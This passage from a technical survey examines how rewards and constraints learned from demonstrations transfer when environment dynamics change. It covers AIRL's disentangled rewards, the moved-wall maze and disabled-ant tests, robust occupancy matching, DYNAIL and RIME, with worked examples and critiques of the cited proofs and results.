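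- A forbidden cell that offered the expert no extra reward leaves no trace in the demonstrations, but may become attractive in the target environment.
- The proof assumes that the inferred cost falls on the forbidden action itself. It may instead fall on the state to which the action leads, as in the example. If new dynamics send the same action to a different forbidden state, the inferred cost does not exclude it.

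Another theorem bounds how much reward the learner loses by planning with an inferred cost. It assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that every policy spends some minimum share of time in each permitted state. The bound grows with the error in the inferred cost and the difference between the environments' dynamics. One of its constants grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so the bound can be too loose to be useful.

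Inferring a constraint may also take more data. Yue and colleagues' upper bounds on the number of samples are proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴ for the correction and 1/(1 − γ)⁶ for the constraint, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.7, the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is about 11. These upper bounds do not prove that inferring a constraint needs more samples, but that method did learn more slowly in the experiments.

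Those experiments used four 7 × 7 grids. Between the source and target environments, the goal's value rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. The transferred corrections led to policies that entered forbidden cells. With the transferred constraints, costs fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's. These tests favour the constraint, because raising the goal's value up to fifteenfold can outweigh a fixed penalty.

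A gentler test used one of the grids with a small positive budget and changed only the goal's value. The correction stayed safe at values up to 1.4 but failed at 1.6 and above, while the inferred constraint was safe at every value up to 2. Yue and colleagues also tested both methods on a simulated two-legged robot with part of its track off limits. They raised its rewards by 10% and added noise to its observations. The correction again failed to prevent violations, and the inferred constraint transferred better.

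An inferred constraint can also fail when the budget is positive, because the size of the cost matters again. In another version of the two-column grid, entering the middle cell has a true cost of 1, but the learner infers 0.85. Discounted over two steps, the inferred cost is 0.417, which exceeds the budget of 0.392 and rules out the short route. In the target, the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time, so the learner's estimate of the expected cost falls to 0.375 and the learner takes the short route. The true expected cost is 0.441, which is still over the budget.

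### What an inferred constraint contains

An inferred constraint can depend on the source dynamics even when the rule behind it does not. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver crossing a forest without hitting trees. The driver avoids the trees and every combination of position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. They prove that a constraint to avoid only the trees and a constraint to avoid this larger region lead to the same optimal policies, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish between them. They also prove that constraint inference recovers the larger region when the expert is soft-optimal and the optimisation is exact.

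That region depends on the car's brakes and steering, so Qadri and colleagues warn against simply transferring it to a different vehicle. A learner that plans afresh mainly risks being too cautious. The region contains the trees, so any policy that stays out of it under the new dynamics also avoids the trees. But a car with better brakes would also avoid places where it could still stop in time. If it started in such a place, it would have no permitted policy.

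Recovering the region accurately usually requires evidence from both inside and outside it. Many methods get this evidence by exploring, which can break the constraint, or from recordings of unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid both. They fit a model of the dynamics to the safe demonstrations and use it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. Since the expert did not take these trajectories, the method treats them as examples of what the constraint forbids. In simulated robot control tasks, it produced safer policies than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. The model is reliable only near the demonstrations, so the method learns little about constraints further away.

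Demonstrations of several tasks can reveal more of a constraint than demonstrations of one. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Each task gives the expert a reason to enter different forbidden states, so the expert's avoidance of them reveals a different part of the constraint.

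*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) also removes the assumption that the learner knows the reward. Its method permits any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of those in the safe demonstrations. If costs are weighted sums of the features, such a policy's cost is no higher than that of the highest-cost demonstration. This holds under any dynamics, but under new dynamics there may be no policy that meets the condition.

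## A moved maze wall and an ant robot with disabled legs

The learners in the last section knew which cells were closed. Fu and colleagues ran two experiments, now the best-known evidence for reward recovery, in which the learner was not told what had changed and had to find out by trial and error what its actions did. In one, a wall in a maze moved to the other side. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. In both, an agent trained afresh on a recovered reward did much better than a policy carried over from the source environment.

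### Splitting the discriminator

The method is called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Like GAIL, it trains a learner against a discriminator. In the basic form described earlier, the discriminator's estimate that a state-action pair came from the expert is

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / [exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)]

where π is the learner's policy and f is a learned function. Training repeats three steps:

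1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these records from the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy using the reward log D − log(1 − D).

Substituting the formula for D into step 3 gives a reward of f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The learner therefore maximises f plus a bonus for randomness with λ = 1, and f takes the place of the expert's reward.

For any given learner, the best possible discriminator outputs d_E(s,a)/[d_E(s,a) + d(s,a)]. Setting the two expressions equal shows what f contains:

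f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log [d_E(s)/d(s)]

The second term is positive in states that the learner visits less than the expert did, so it draws the learner towards them. This term shrinks to zero as the learner improves. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) object in *f-IRL* that f therefore depends on the current policy during training and cannot count as a fixed reward until training has converged.

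At convergence only log π_E(a|s) is left, and a planner that uses it as the reward will mimic the expert. For a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, log π_E(a|s) is the *advantage function*, the value of taking action a in state s minus the value of s.

Suppose the expert chose its preferred action 98% of the time in every cell, and at the wall it turned towards the other side 1% of the time. The wall then moves into the expert's path, leaving the other side open. Pushing against the wall gives a reward of log 0.98, or −0.02, at every step, for a return of −2.0 at a discount factor of 0.99. Going round the open side gives a reward of log 0.01, or −4.6, at the turn and at best −0.02 at each later step, for a return of −6.6 at best. The learner gets a higher return by pushing against the wall for ever, because reaching the goal adds nothing to its reward.

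Fu and colleagues deal with this by splitting f into two learned functions:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward term g depends only on the state. The rest has the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential, and accounts for the part of the advantage that comes from the dynamics. The learner keeps g and uses it as the reward to train a new policy in the target environment.

The optimal expert's advantage function in the original corridor is the shaped reward that kept the planner in A after the controls were reversed. The split separates this function into g, which is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, and h, which is 0.5 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C. A planner that uses g alone goes to C under either set of controls.

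Fu and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the expert's value function plus a constant. The proof assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, that the true reward depends only on the state, and that the dynamics meet a condition explained below. The constant in the reward is harmless if episodes cannot end early. If they can, a positive constant favours prolonging the episode and a negative one favours ending it. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) avoids one source of this bias by also learning a reward for the time after an episode ends, instead of setting it to zero as many implementations do.

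### When a state-only reward transfers

Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. Their main theorem is that if the true reward is state-only and a recovered state-only reward reproduces the expert's behaviour in the source environment, the recovered reward is disentangled for all dynamics.

The argument starts from the feasible set of a soft-optimal expert, in which any two rewards differ by potential shaping. If r is the true reward and r′ the recovered one, there is a potential Φ such that, for every state and every action,

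r′(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Neither r′(s) nor r(s) depends on the action, so the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action. If transitions are deterministic, all the states that the agent can reach in one step from s must have equal potential.

The *decomposability condition* extends this equality to the whole environment. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links joins them. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other, and then Φ is constant and r′ equals r plus a constant. The corridor meets the condition because the agent can reach all three cells in one step from B. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments meet it too.

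The earlier ring of ten cells would fail the condition if it had no "stay" action. Each move would then take the agent from an even-numbered cell to an odd one or back, so even cells would be linked only to even cells. With a potential of 1 in even cells and 0 in odd ones, and a discount factor of 0.9, shaping subtracts 1 from the reward in even cells and adds 0.9 in odd cells. In the source environment this lowers the return of every policy that starts in an even cell by 1, so the shaping cannot be inferred from the expert's behaviour. If the target environment allows staying, the goal, cell 4, is worth 1 − 1 = 0 per step under the recovered reward, while any odd cell is worth 0.9. The learner therefore settles in an odd cell and never collects the true reward.

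The theorem as stated also covers random dynamics, but the proof has a gap in that case because equal expected potentials do not imply equal potentials. For example, if every action sent the agent to a cell drawn at random, all the cells would be linked, but the expert's choices would carry no information about the reward.

Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy. The condition is that P − I, where I is the identity matrix, has rank one less than the number of states. They argue that, as the discount factor approaches 1, this is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The ring without "stay" is a counterexample. Its matrix has the required rank, but the misleading reward above is still feasible, and a discount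 factor closer to 1 does not rule it out. The proof averages the shaping equation over the expert's actions and so drops the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately.

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) use random matrix theory to show that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. They model the unknown dynamics as a random matrix in which every state can lead to every other, so any two states are linked anyway. But a position in a maze leads only to its neighbours. The analysis allows for some obstacles, though they acknowledge that it limits how many.

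According to a converse theorem, a reward is disentangled for all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. Fu and colleagues support this with an environment of three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. Moving those rewards one step earlier, to the actions a and b, leaves the best policy unchanged. But if a new environment swaps the destinations of a and b, a learner using the moved rewards keeps choosing a and receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

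This example rules out rewards that depend on the state and action. The theorem's wording also covers rewards that depend on the next state, but the shaped next-state reward from the reversed corridor is a counterexample.

Both theorems assume that the true reward is state-only. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this is unrealistic for robots, because rewards for walking and running normally include a penalty for large actions. A state-only reward cannot represent one. In cell C of the corridor, "right" and "stay" have the same result, so under any state-only reward a soft-optimal agent chooses them equally often. An expert penalised for effort would choose "stay" more often.

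Qureshi and colleagues keep a reward on states and actions and fix the potential instead. They set it to the agent's *empowerment*, a measure of how much its actions can influence the next state. They report that the resulting rewards transfer in the same maze and ant tests. This is hard to explain by the recovery of the true reward. With certain outcomes and a discriminator at its optimum, the learned reward is

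log π_E(a|s) + Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)

where Φ is the empowerment. In a fully linked environment it matches the true reward up to a constant only if empowerment and the expert's value function differ by a constant, and a valuable goal may well lie in a corner where the agent can do very little. Their own explanation is that empowerment stops the policy from fitting the demonstrations too closely.

### The two tests and their results

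Fu and colleagues began with small random environments of 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in one state. The state-only version of AIRL recovered this reward, while the state-action version recovered a shaped advantage function. After they drew new dynamics, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on the state-action reward did barely better than acting at random.

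The gap in the proof did not matter here, even though the dynamics were random. Each state gives three equations relating the expected potentials of its four actions, so there are 48 equations for 16 potentials. With randomly drawn dynamics, only a constant potential satisfies them all.

In the maze test, a point moves through a small two-dimensional maze to a goal. It has to pass the wall on the left during training and on the right in the target environment. In the ant test, a four-legged robot learns to run forwards, and in the target environment its two front legs are smaller and disabled. According to Arnob, the setting that converts actions into joint torques is 1 for the disabled joints and 150 for the others, so the disabled legs hardly respond.

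The experts were policies trained on the true reward, which the learners never saw. For each recovered reward, Fu and colleagues trained a new policy in the target environment with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small, controlled steps. They also included GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better. The maze score for the true reward is one that Arnob later obtained with a different training algorithm.

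| What the learner took to the target | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL reward on state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward on state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward on state and action | heads for the old, blocked path | does not move forward |
| AIRL reward on state only | reaches the goal consistently | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | about −7.4 (Arnob) | 315.5 |

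The original expert ran sideways, but the disabled ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. No demonstration contained this movement, so the ant cannot have copied it.

The two AIRL rows are the best comparison because they differ only in the inputs to the reward. Both versions were retrained in the target environment, so retraining alone was not enough for success, and the kind of reward mattered. The GAN-GCL rows are weak evidence about transfer, because GAN-GCL scored only 461 on an intact ant in a separate imitation test, where AIRL scored 1,239.

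Fu and colleagues trained GAIL in the source environment and moved the policy to the target environment without further training, while the AIRL learner had a full training run in the target environment to discover the new wall or the disabled legs. The GAIL row therefore shows only that a fixed policy can fail when the dynamics change. A fair test of occupancy matching would require training GAIL in the target environment against the old demonstrations.

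AIRL scored lower in the source environment when its reward left out actions. In the imitation test, it scored 1,089 on the intact ant with a state-only reward and 1,239 with a reward on states and actions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the scores were 892 and 1,840. These gaps fit Qureshi and colleagues' objection that rewards for movement include a penalty on actions, although the state-only version may also be harder to train.

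### Repeating the ant test

Ni and colleagues could not reproduce AIRL's published performance on the ant test, so they reported the original score of 130.3 in their comparison.

Their own method, f-IRL, combines occupancy matching with reward recovery. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a soft-optimal policy on the current state-only reward.
2. Compare the policy's state-only occupancy with the expert's.
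3. Change the reward so that the next policy's occupancy will be closer.

For step 3, they derive the exact gradient for a family of distances that includes the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences. The gradient is proportional to the covariance, across the learner's trajectories, between two quantities. The first is a total that falls as a trajectory passes through more states that the learner visits too rarely. The second is how strongly each reward parameter affects the trajectory's total reward. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward of trajectories through those states.

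GAIL's discriminator loses its information about the expert when the policy's occupancy measure exactly matches the expert's. In f-IRL, the match depends on the reward, because the policy is always optimal for the current reward. Once the occupancy measures match, the gradient is zero and the reward stops changing.

Ni and colleagues tested this by training a new policy from scratch on the finished reward, still in the source environment. With one demonstration, policies trained on f-IRL's rewards achieved 82% to 102% of the expert's return on four simulated robots. The policy trained on AIRL's reward achieved −3% on HalfCheetah, the only one of the four on which their version of AIRL had learned anything.

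Fu and colleagues had noticed a related problem. A reward fitted to the current policy can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a policy on that reward from scratch. They reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and MaxEnt IRL, which fits a reward by maximum likelihood under the soft-optimal model, scored 145.5. Both used state-only rewards, so the case for such rewards on this task does not depend on AIRL, whose result Ni and colleagues could not reproduce.

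Their comparison lists GAIL's maze score, −29.9, as its ant score, which was −58.8. An additional comparison lists 232.5 for f-IRL, but that is the score of its best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, compared with figures carried over from the earlier table.

A larger problem is that the true-reward score of 315.5 may be far below what the disabled ant can achieve. Arnob trained an agent on the true reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses past experience and includes a bonus for randomness, and it averaged 1,089. If the episodes were equally long, TRPO reached less than a third of the achievable score, and 130.3, which is 41% of TRPO's score, is a much smaller share of it. Ni and colleagues also used SAC for retraining, so by this measure f-IRL's 141.1 is only 13% of the achievable score.

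A poor score in the target environment can mean that the recovered reward is wrong or that the algorithm failed to find a good policy for it. Training with the same algorithm on the true reward distinguishes these two causes, but only for that algorithm.

Arnob also tried a version of AIRL that uses SAC throughout. It solved the moved-wall maze, but its results varied widely between runs, and it failed on the disabled ant. The learner began the new task with the policy it had learned on the old one, and that policy explored little. In the maze, starting each episode at a random point along the expert's behaviour improved the scores and made them more consistent. Arnob suggests that the particular changes to the ant's legs may have suited the original method, and does not conclude that transfer to the disabled ant is impossible with SAC.

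### Which algorithm trains the policy

Zhang and Zhou compared four combinations of training algorithms. They used either SAC or proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with AIRL, then used either algorithm to retrain a policy in the target environment. Like TRPO, PPO learns only from the current policy's experience.

They tested each combination with five random seeds on five pairs of environments. Two were the original moved-wall maze and disabled ant. Two more transferred a reward to a third, more complicated maze, one from a simple maze and the other from a more intricate one. The last pair doubled the length of the ant's legs. The experts were SAC agents, with average returns of −7.73 and −10.61 in the two source mazes and 2,519 on the ant. They report the results for the target environments as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

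| Source algorithm | Target algorithm | Result in the target environments |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | SAC | close to training on the true reward in all five pairs |
| PPO | PPO | among the best two in the moved-wall maze, behind PPO then SAC overall |
| SAC | SAC | poor |
| SAC | PPO | poor |

The ranking was reversed in the source environments, where AIRL with SAC learned faster and imitated the expert better than AIRL with PPO. How well a learner imitates the expert is therefore a poor guide to whether its reward will transfer.

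Zhang and Zhou saved six versions of the reward over the last million steps of training in the source environment, and all of them transferred well, so the good results did not depend on stopping at a lucky moment. They used a million steps of demonstrations but got similar results with 10,000.

In these tests, rewards learned with PPO supported nearly the same performance as the true reward once SAC trained the new policy. TRPO's weakness as a planner may therefore account for much of the low ant score that Fu and colleagues originally reported. The tests also suggest a reason for later failures, since Arnob used SAC inside AIRL, as did Ni and colleagues.

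It is less clear why SAC would spoil the recovered reward. Zhang and Zhou attribute this to SAC's bonus for randomness. They derive an extra term in the recovered reward, proportional to the expected logarithm of the expert's policy at the next step. This term depends on the source dynamics, so it would not transfer. The derivation assumes that the learner has a bonus but the expert maximised its reward without one. However, the experts in their tests were trained with SAC, so they had a bonus too. The theorem of Fu and colleagues also assumes an expert with a bonus, although Zhang and Zhou say it assumes the standard objective.

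The bonus may cause another problem. AIRL's reward for the policy, f(s,a) − log π(a|s), already contains a bonus of size 1. PPO maximises that reward as it stands, while SAC adds a second bonus of size α. With both bonuses, even if f were log π_E(a|s), the best policy would be more random than the expert's, so training could not settle on the expert's policy. Arnob compared several rewards for SAC and found that g(s) alone, without the −log π term, gave the best imitation. This fits the explanation, but the comparison used one environment and one seed.

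Zhang and colleagues give a different reason. PPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns from data generated by the policy it is improving, while SAC is *off-policy* and also learns from data from older policies. They argue that correcting for the difference between the current and older policies requires weighting each sample by π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), where π_b is the older policy, and that the variance of these weights makes the reward unstable. However, SAC does not normally use such weights, and they do not appear in the update that Arnob gives for it.

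An off-policy algorithm without a bonus for randomness could help to separate these explanations. Zhang and Zhou tried one such algorithm, TD3, in AIRL. Its returns in the source maze varied so much between seeds that it was too unreliable for imitation or for learning a reward to transfer. They attribute this to vanishing gradients, because a deterministic policy explores little and its behaviour may overlap too little with the expert's for the discriminator to guide it.

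The f-IRL results count against blaming SAC in general. Ni and colleagues used SAC both to learn the rewards and to retrain policies on them. In the source environment, the new policies came close to the expert's return on three of the four robots. Their method does not add −log π to the reward before passing it to SAC, so it applies the entropy bonus only once.

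## Dynamics under which the expert's occupancy cannot be reproduced

After the maze wall moved, no policy could reproduce the expert's occupancy, because the wall now blocked the expert's path. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies how a learner that matches occupancy performs when the dynamics change. The learner is given the target's dynamics and the expert's state-only occupancy, but not the source dynamics. Among the policies that reproduce that occupancy in the target, it looks for the one with the highest entropy. By Ho and Ermon's duality, this is the same as inferring a state-only reward using the target's dynamics and then planning with that reward. The reward is therefore inferred as if the expert had acted in the target.

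### When an exact match exists

Write ρ(s) for the expert's state-only occupancy, P′ for the target dynamics and μ for the starting distribution. A policy π reproduces ρ in the target if it satisfies the flow equations there:

ρ(s) − (1 − γ)μ(s) = γ Σ ρ(s′) π(a′|s′) P′(s|s′,a′) for every state s

Since ρ is fixed, the only unknowns are the action probabilities, which must also sum to 1 in each state. With n states and m actions, there are 2n linear equations in nm unknowns. A linear system has a solution if and only if adding its constants to the coefficient matrix as an extra column leaves the matrix's rank (its number of independent rows) unchanged. Viano and colleagues give this as the condition for an exact match.

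The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a solution may contain negative probabilities. In a variant of their three-state example, action a leads from the start to a goal and action b leads to a pit, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. In the source environment, a always works, so the expert always chooses it and never enters the pit. In the target environment, a fails 10% of the time and drops the agent into the pit. The equations have a solution, but it requires the learner to choose a with probability 1.11 and b with probability −0.11.

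Viano and colleagues also offer a simpler test, in which full rank of a matrix guarantees a match, but the matrix can never have full rank. Its flow rows add up to a weighted sum of its rows for the action probabilities. A reliable test is a linear program that includes the flow equations and requires every probability to be at least zero.

Failing this test does not always harm the learner. In the example, no policy lets the learner visit the goal as often as the expert did, so training keeps raising the goal's reward. The learner's policy approaches one that always chooses a, which is the best policy in the target environment.

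### What a match can cost

If the two environments are swapped, as in the original example, action a fails 10% of the time in the source and never in the target. The expert still always chooses a, but lands in the pit by accident 10% of the time. An exact match now exists, but to achieve it the learner must choose b 10% of the time and enter the pit on purpose.

Viano and colleagues bound the loss from matching by

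γ R D / (1 − γ)²

Here R is the largest absolute reward, and D, which lies between 0 and 2, is the largest ℓ1 distance between the source's and the target's next-state probabilities for any state-action pair. The proof assumes that the learner matches the expert's occupancy exactly, that the expert is optimal, and that the reward depends only on the state. The learner's return in the target then equals the expert's return in the source, because both spend the same share of time in each state. The loss is therefore the difference between the best returns in the two environments, which an earlier theorem bounds. An exact match is also impossible if the expert's return in the source exceeds the best possible return in the target.

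In the example, R = 1 and D = 0.2. The table compares the learner's loss with the bound and with the loss of the worst policy, which always chooses b.

| Discount factor | Learner's loss | Bound | Worst policy's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 1.56 | 4.67 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 1,980 | 198 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is ten times the greatest possible loss. The returns of two policies can differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ), so at this discount factor the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.02.

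The loss in this example grows in proportion to D, but it grows with 1/(1 − γ) and not with its square. The example therefore does not prove that the bound is tight, although Viano and colleagues cite it as proof. The loss grows with the square when the accident can happen at every step. Suppose the agent starts in the goal. In the source, each step it stays there carries a 0.1% risk of falling into the pit, and in the target there is no risk. D is then 0.002. At a discount factor of 0.99, a learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy loses 18.0, close to the bound of 19.8.

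Reward recovery does better in the three-state example if the learner knows the source dynamics. The expert went to the pit as rarely as the source allowed, so the inferred reward favours the goal, and a planner in the target always chooses action a, with zero loss. Viano and colleagues also derive a bound for this approach, but it is more than twice the bound for matching. Comparing the two bounds is therefore not a reliable way to tell which method loses less.

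### Is state-action matching ever possible?

Viano and colleagues use state-only occupancies partly because they argue that any change in dynamics makes it impossible for a policy to match the expert's state-action occupancy. They reason that equal state-action occupancies imply equal policies, and that the same policy cannot have the same state occupancy under different dynamics. The second claim is false if the dynamics differ only at state-action pairs the expert never visits.

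In the original corridor, the expert plays right, right and then stay. Suppose playing left in A in the target takes the agent straight to C instead of into the wall. D is then 2, the largest possible value, but because the expert never plays left, repeating its policy gives exactly the same state-action occupancy as before.

In general, an exact state-action match exists if and only if, for every state s,

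Σ [P′(s|s′,a′) − P(s|s′,a′)] d_E(s′,a′) = 0

where P is the source dynamics and d_E is the expert's state-action occupancy. Pairs with zero occupancy drop out of the sum. Changes to pairs that the expert did use can cancel, for example if two equally common pairs exchange destinations. Such coincidences are rare, so the claim is a good guide for an expert that uses every action, as a soft-optimal expert does. The reversed corridor is a more typical case, in which only the state-only occupancy can be matched.

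The corridor with the short cut also shows that an exact match can be a poor outcome. If the expert's aim was to be in C, matching the expert gives the learner a return of 0.5, as in the source, but taking the short cut would give 1.

### Matching with an opponent

To reduce the loss from matching, Viano and colleagues add an opponent during training. At each step the learner's action takes effect with probability α, and otherwise the opponent's does. The algorithm repeats three steps:

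1. Compute the state-only occupancy in the target when the learner and the opponent share control.
2. Raise the reward of states that they visit less than the expert did, and lower the reward of states that they visit more.
3. Solve the game in which the learner maximises this reward plus a bonus for randomness and the opponent minimises it.

After training, the learner acts alone. The opponent is meant to account for the expert's accidents so that the learner does not have to reproduce them. In the three-state example, the opponent always chooses b. With α = 0.9, its moves alone put the agent in the pit 10% of the time, and the learner can match the expert by always choosing a. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss depends on α as follows.

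| α | Learner's probability of choosing a | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no opponent) | 0.90 | 19.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.947 | 10.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Choosing the right α requires an estimate of how much the dynamics differ. Viano and colleagues recommend setting 1 − α to about D/2. They suggest estimating the source dynamics from the demonstrations or from other information.

The method also assumes that the expert entered the pit by accident. State-only demonstrations would look the same if action a had worked perfectly and the expert had chosen the pit 10% of the time, in which case the opponent would remove a real preference. The expert's actions would distinguish the two cases, since an expert that always chose a did not mean to enter the pit. Behavioural cloning is optimal in this example because it copies those actions. State-action matching with the ℓ1 distance also uses them, but at a discount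 factor of 0.99 the first step has only 1% of the weight, so the learner still chooses b 10% of the time to match what happened later.

The robust method's general guarantee is weaker than that of plain matching when an exact match exists. In the three-state example with α = 0.9, the bound rises from 1,980 to 3,980, although the true loss falls to zero. The support for the method therefore comes from examples and experiments.

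### Grid worlds with different amounts of noise

Viano and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds with a separate reward for each cell, and on a fifth, ObjectWorld, where a neural network represents a reward that depends on the distance to coloured objects. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability ε a move takes it to a cell drawn uniformly at random. The source's ε ranged from 0 to 0.2 and the target's from 0 to 0.1, so the largest D was just under 0.4. The discount factor was 0.7 in ObjectWorld and 0.99 in the other four. In those four, even the smallest non-zero mismatch, with D about 0.1, was too large for the bound to be informative.

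The paper presents the scores as curves, without a table. As the source became noisier than the target, plain matching fell steadily further below the best possible return, while the robust learner stayed much closer to it. When the source had little noise, the robust learner sometimes did slightly worse than plain matching. The main comparison gives the robust method an advantage because it shows the best of four values of α (0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95) as judged by the true reward. A learner in the target could not make that choice.

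A further test fixed the target's noise at 0.05 and varied α.

| α | Source noise above which the return fell steadily |
|---|---|
| 1 (no opponent) | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |

These results fit the rule that 1 − α should be about the difference in noise. With too weak an opponent, the return declines steadily, as it does with plain matching, but later. Too strong an opponent also lowers the return, but by less. When the source was less noisy than the target, performance was generally good with or without an opponent, as the three-state example suggests.

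The continuous-control test used a flat area with a heavy penalty around its centre. The agent had to travel from one corner to a goal region. With probability ε, the environment replaced the agent's action with a step towards the centre. A version of the robust method did better than the corresponding method without an opponent over the same range of noise levels, averaged over five runs. This noise suits the method because, like the opponent, it pushes the agent towards low reward.

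In every test, the source and target environments differed only in how often moves went wrong. The experiments do not cover reversed controls, blocked routes or a changed body.

### Leaving out actions or correcting for the change

The simplest fix is to match states alone, which requires only a model of the target environment or the chance to practise there. This works when different actions can produce the same movements. If the target environment rules out some of those movements, the learner needs a more modest objective. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes two approaches. One introduces an intermediate distribution of states, moves the learner's distribution towards it, and moves it towards the expert's. The other discards or downweights demonstrations that the learner cannot follow. One method of this second kind uses a model to infer the action between two successive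 states, and this model can be hard to learn accurately.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, keep the expert's actions and add a correction for the change in dynamics. Their method, DYNAIL, starts from AIRL's reward and adds

η [log P(s′|s,a) − log P′(s′|s,a)]

where η sets the strength of the correction. Averaged over what happens in the target, the correction is never positive. It penalises actions whose effects in the target would have been unlikely in the source, and is zero where the dynamics have not changed.

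The learner does not need to know P or P′. Liu and colleagues train two classifiers to distinguish the demonstrations' steps from the learner's own steps in the target. One classifier sees the state, the action and the next state, and the other sees only the state and the action. The log-odds of the first reflect differences in both behaviour and dynamics, while those of the second reflect only differences in behaviour. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the bracket above. The learner therefore needs demonstrations that include actions, and it must be able to practise in the target, but it does not need access to the source or a reward.

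The method assumes that every transition possible in the target was also possible in the source. Otherwise, the penalty can be infinite. In the reversed corridor, only "stay" still has its old effect, so the correction would keep the learner in A. A large penalty is useful near a new obstacle, but it would also deter the learner from using a new shortcut.

Liu and colleagues tested DYNAIL on simulated ants with one or two crippled legs, using 40 demonstrations from an intact ant. They trained AIRL and several other imitation methods in the target environment on the same demonstrations. This is close to the comparison missing from the original ant test, which moved GAIL's policy to the target without retraining it. All the methods did well on the intact ant, but the others fell further behind DYNAIL as the number of crippled legs rose. The paper again reports the results, averaged over 20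 runs, only as curves.

DYNAIL also did best on five other tasks with damaged bodies, obstacles or low friction. In one of these, where a running robot faced an obstacle, it scored higher than an agent trained on the true reward. That agent tended to run backwards, which was easier to learn, and the obstacle stopped it. DYNAIL had demonstrations of a robot running forwards. Its theoretical guarantee is of limited help here because it concerns how the learned policy would behave in the source environment.

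### Training one policy on several dynamics

A learner may have no chance to practise in the target environment. For this case, *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) trains one policy in several environments, for example with gravity at 50% and 150% of its normal strength. Each of these environments has its own expert, and the learner must be able to practise in all of them.

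The method, RIME, trains a discriminator for each pair of environment and expert, which compares the learner's behaviour in that environment with that expert's demonstrations. For each state-action pair, the learner's reward comes from the expert it resembles least, so the policy cannot do well by copying one expert and ignoring the others.

A policy's average occupancy over several environments determines the policy in every state it visits. In a given state, the policy chooses actions in the same proportions in every environment, so dividing the average occupancy of each state-action pair by that of its state gives the probability of the action. Chae and colleagues argue that ordinary occupancy matching is unsuitable here because the average occupancy does not determine the policy, but this reason is incorrect. The difficulty is that there may be no single policy with the experts' average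 occupancy.

RIME is also closer to occupancy matching in practice than in its derivation. The derivation compares action choices in the states that the learner visits, which requires weighting each demonstrated state by how much more often the learner visits it than the expert did. Chae and colleagues set these weights to 1, because estimating them made almost no difference on most tasks. Each discriminator then compares occupancies, as GAIL's does. RIME differs from their closest occupancy-matching baseline mainly in picking the least similar expert separately for each state-action pair, rather than once for each environment. RIME did better than this baseline at gravity strengths between those used in training.

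RIME needs no data from the target, but the person training it has to choose environments that cover the likely changes.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reduces what the learner needs to demonstrations from one source environment, with no interaction in any environment. It assumes a limit on how far the dynamics may change. The learner minimises its average difference from the expert's choice of action over the states the expert would visit under the worst-case dynamics within that limit. In effect, this is behavioural cloning with extra weight on demonstrated steps that might become more common when the dynamics change.

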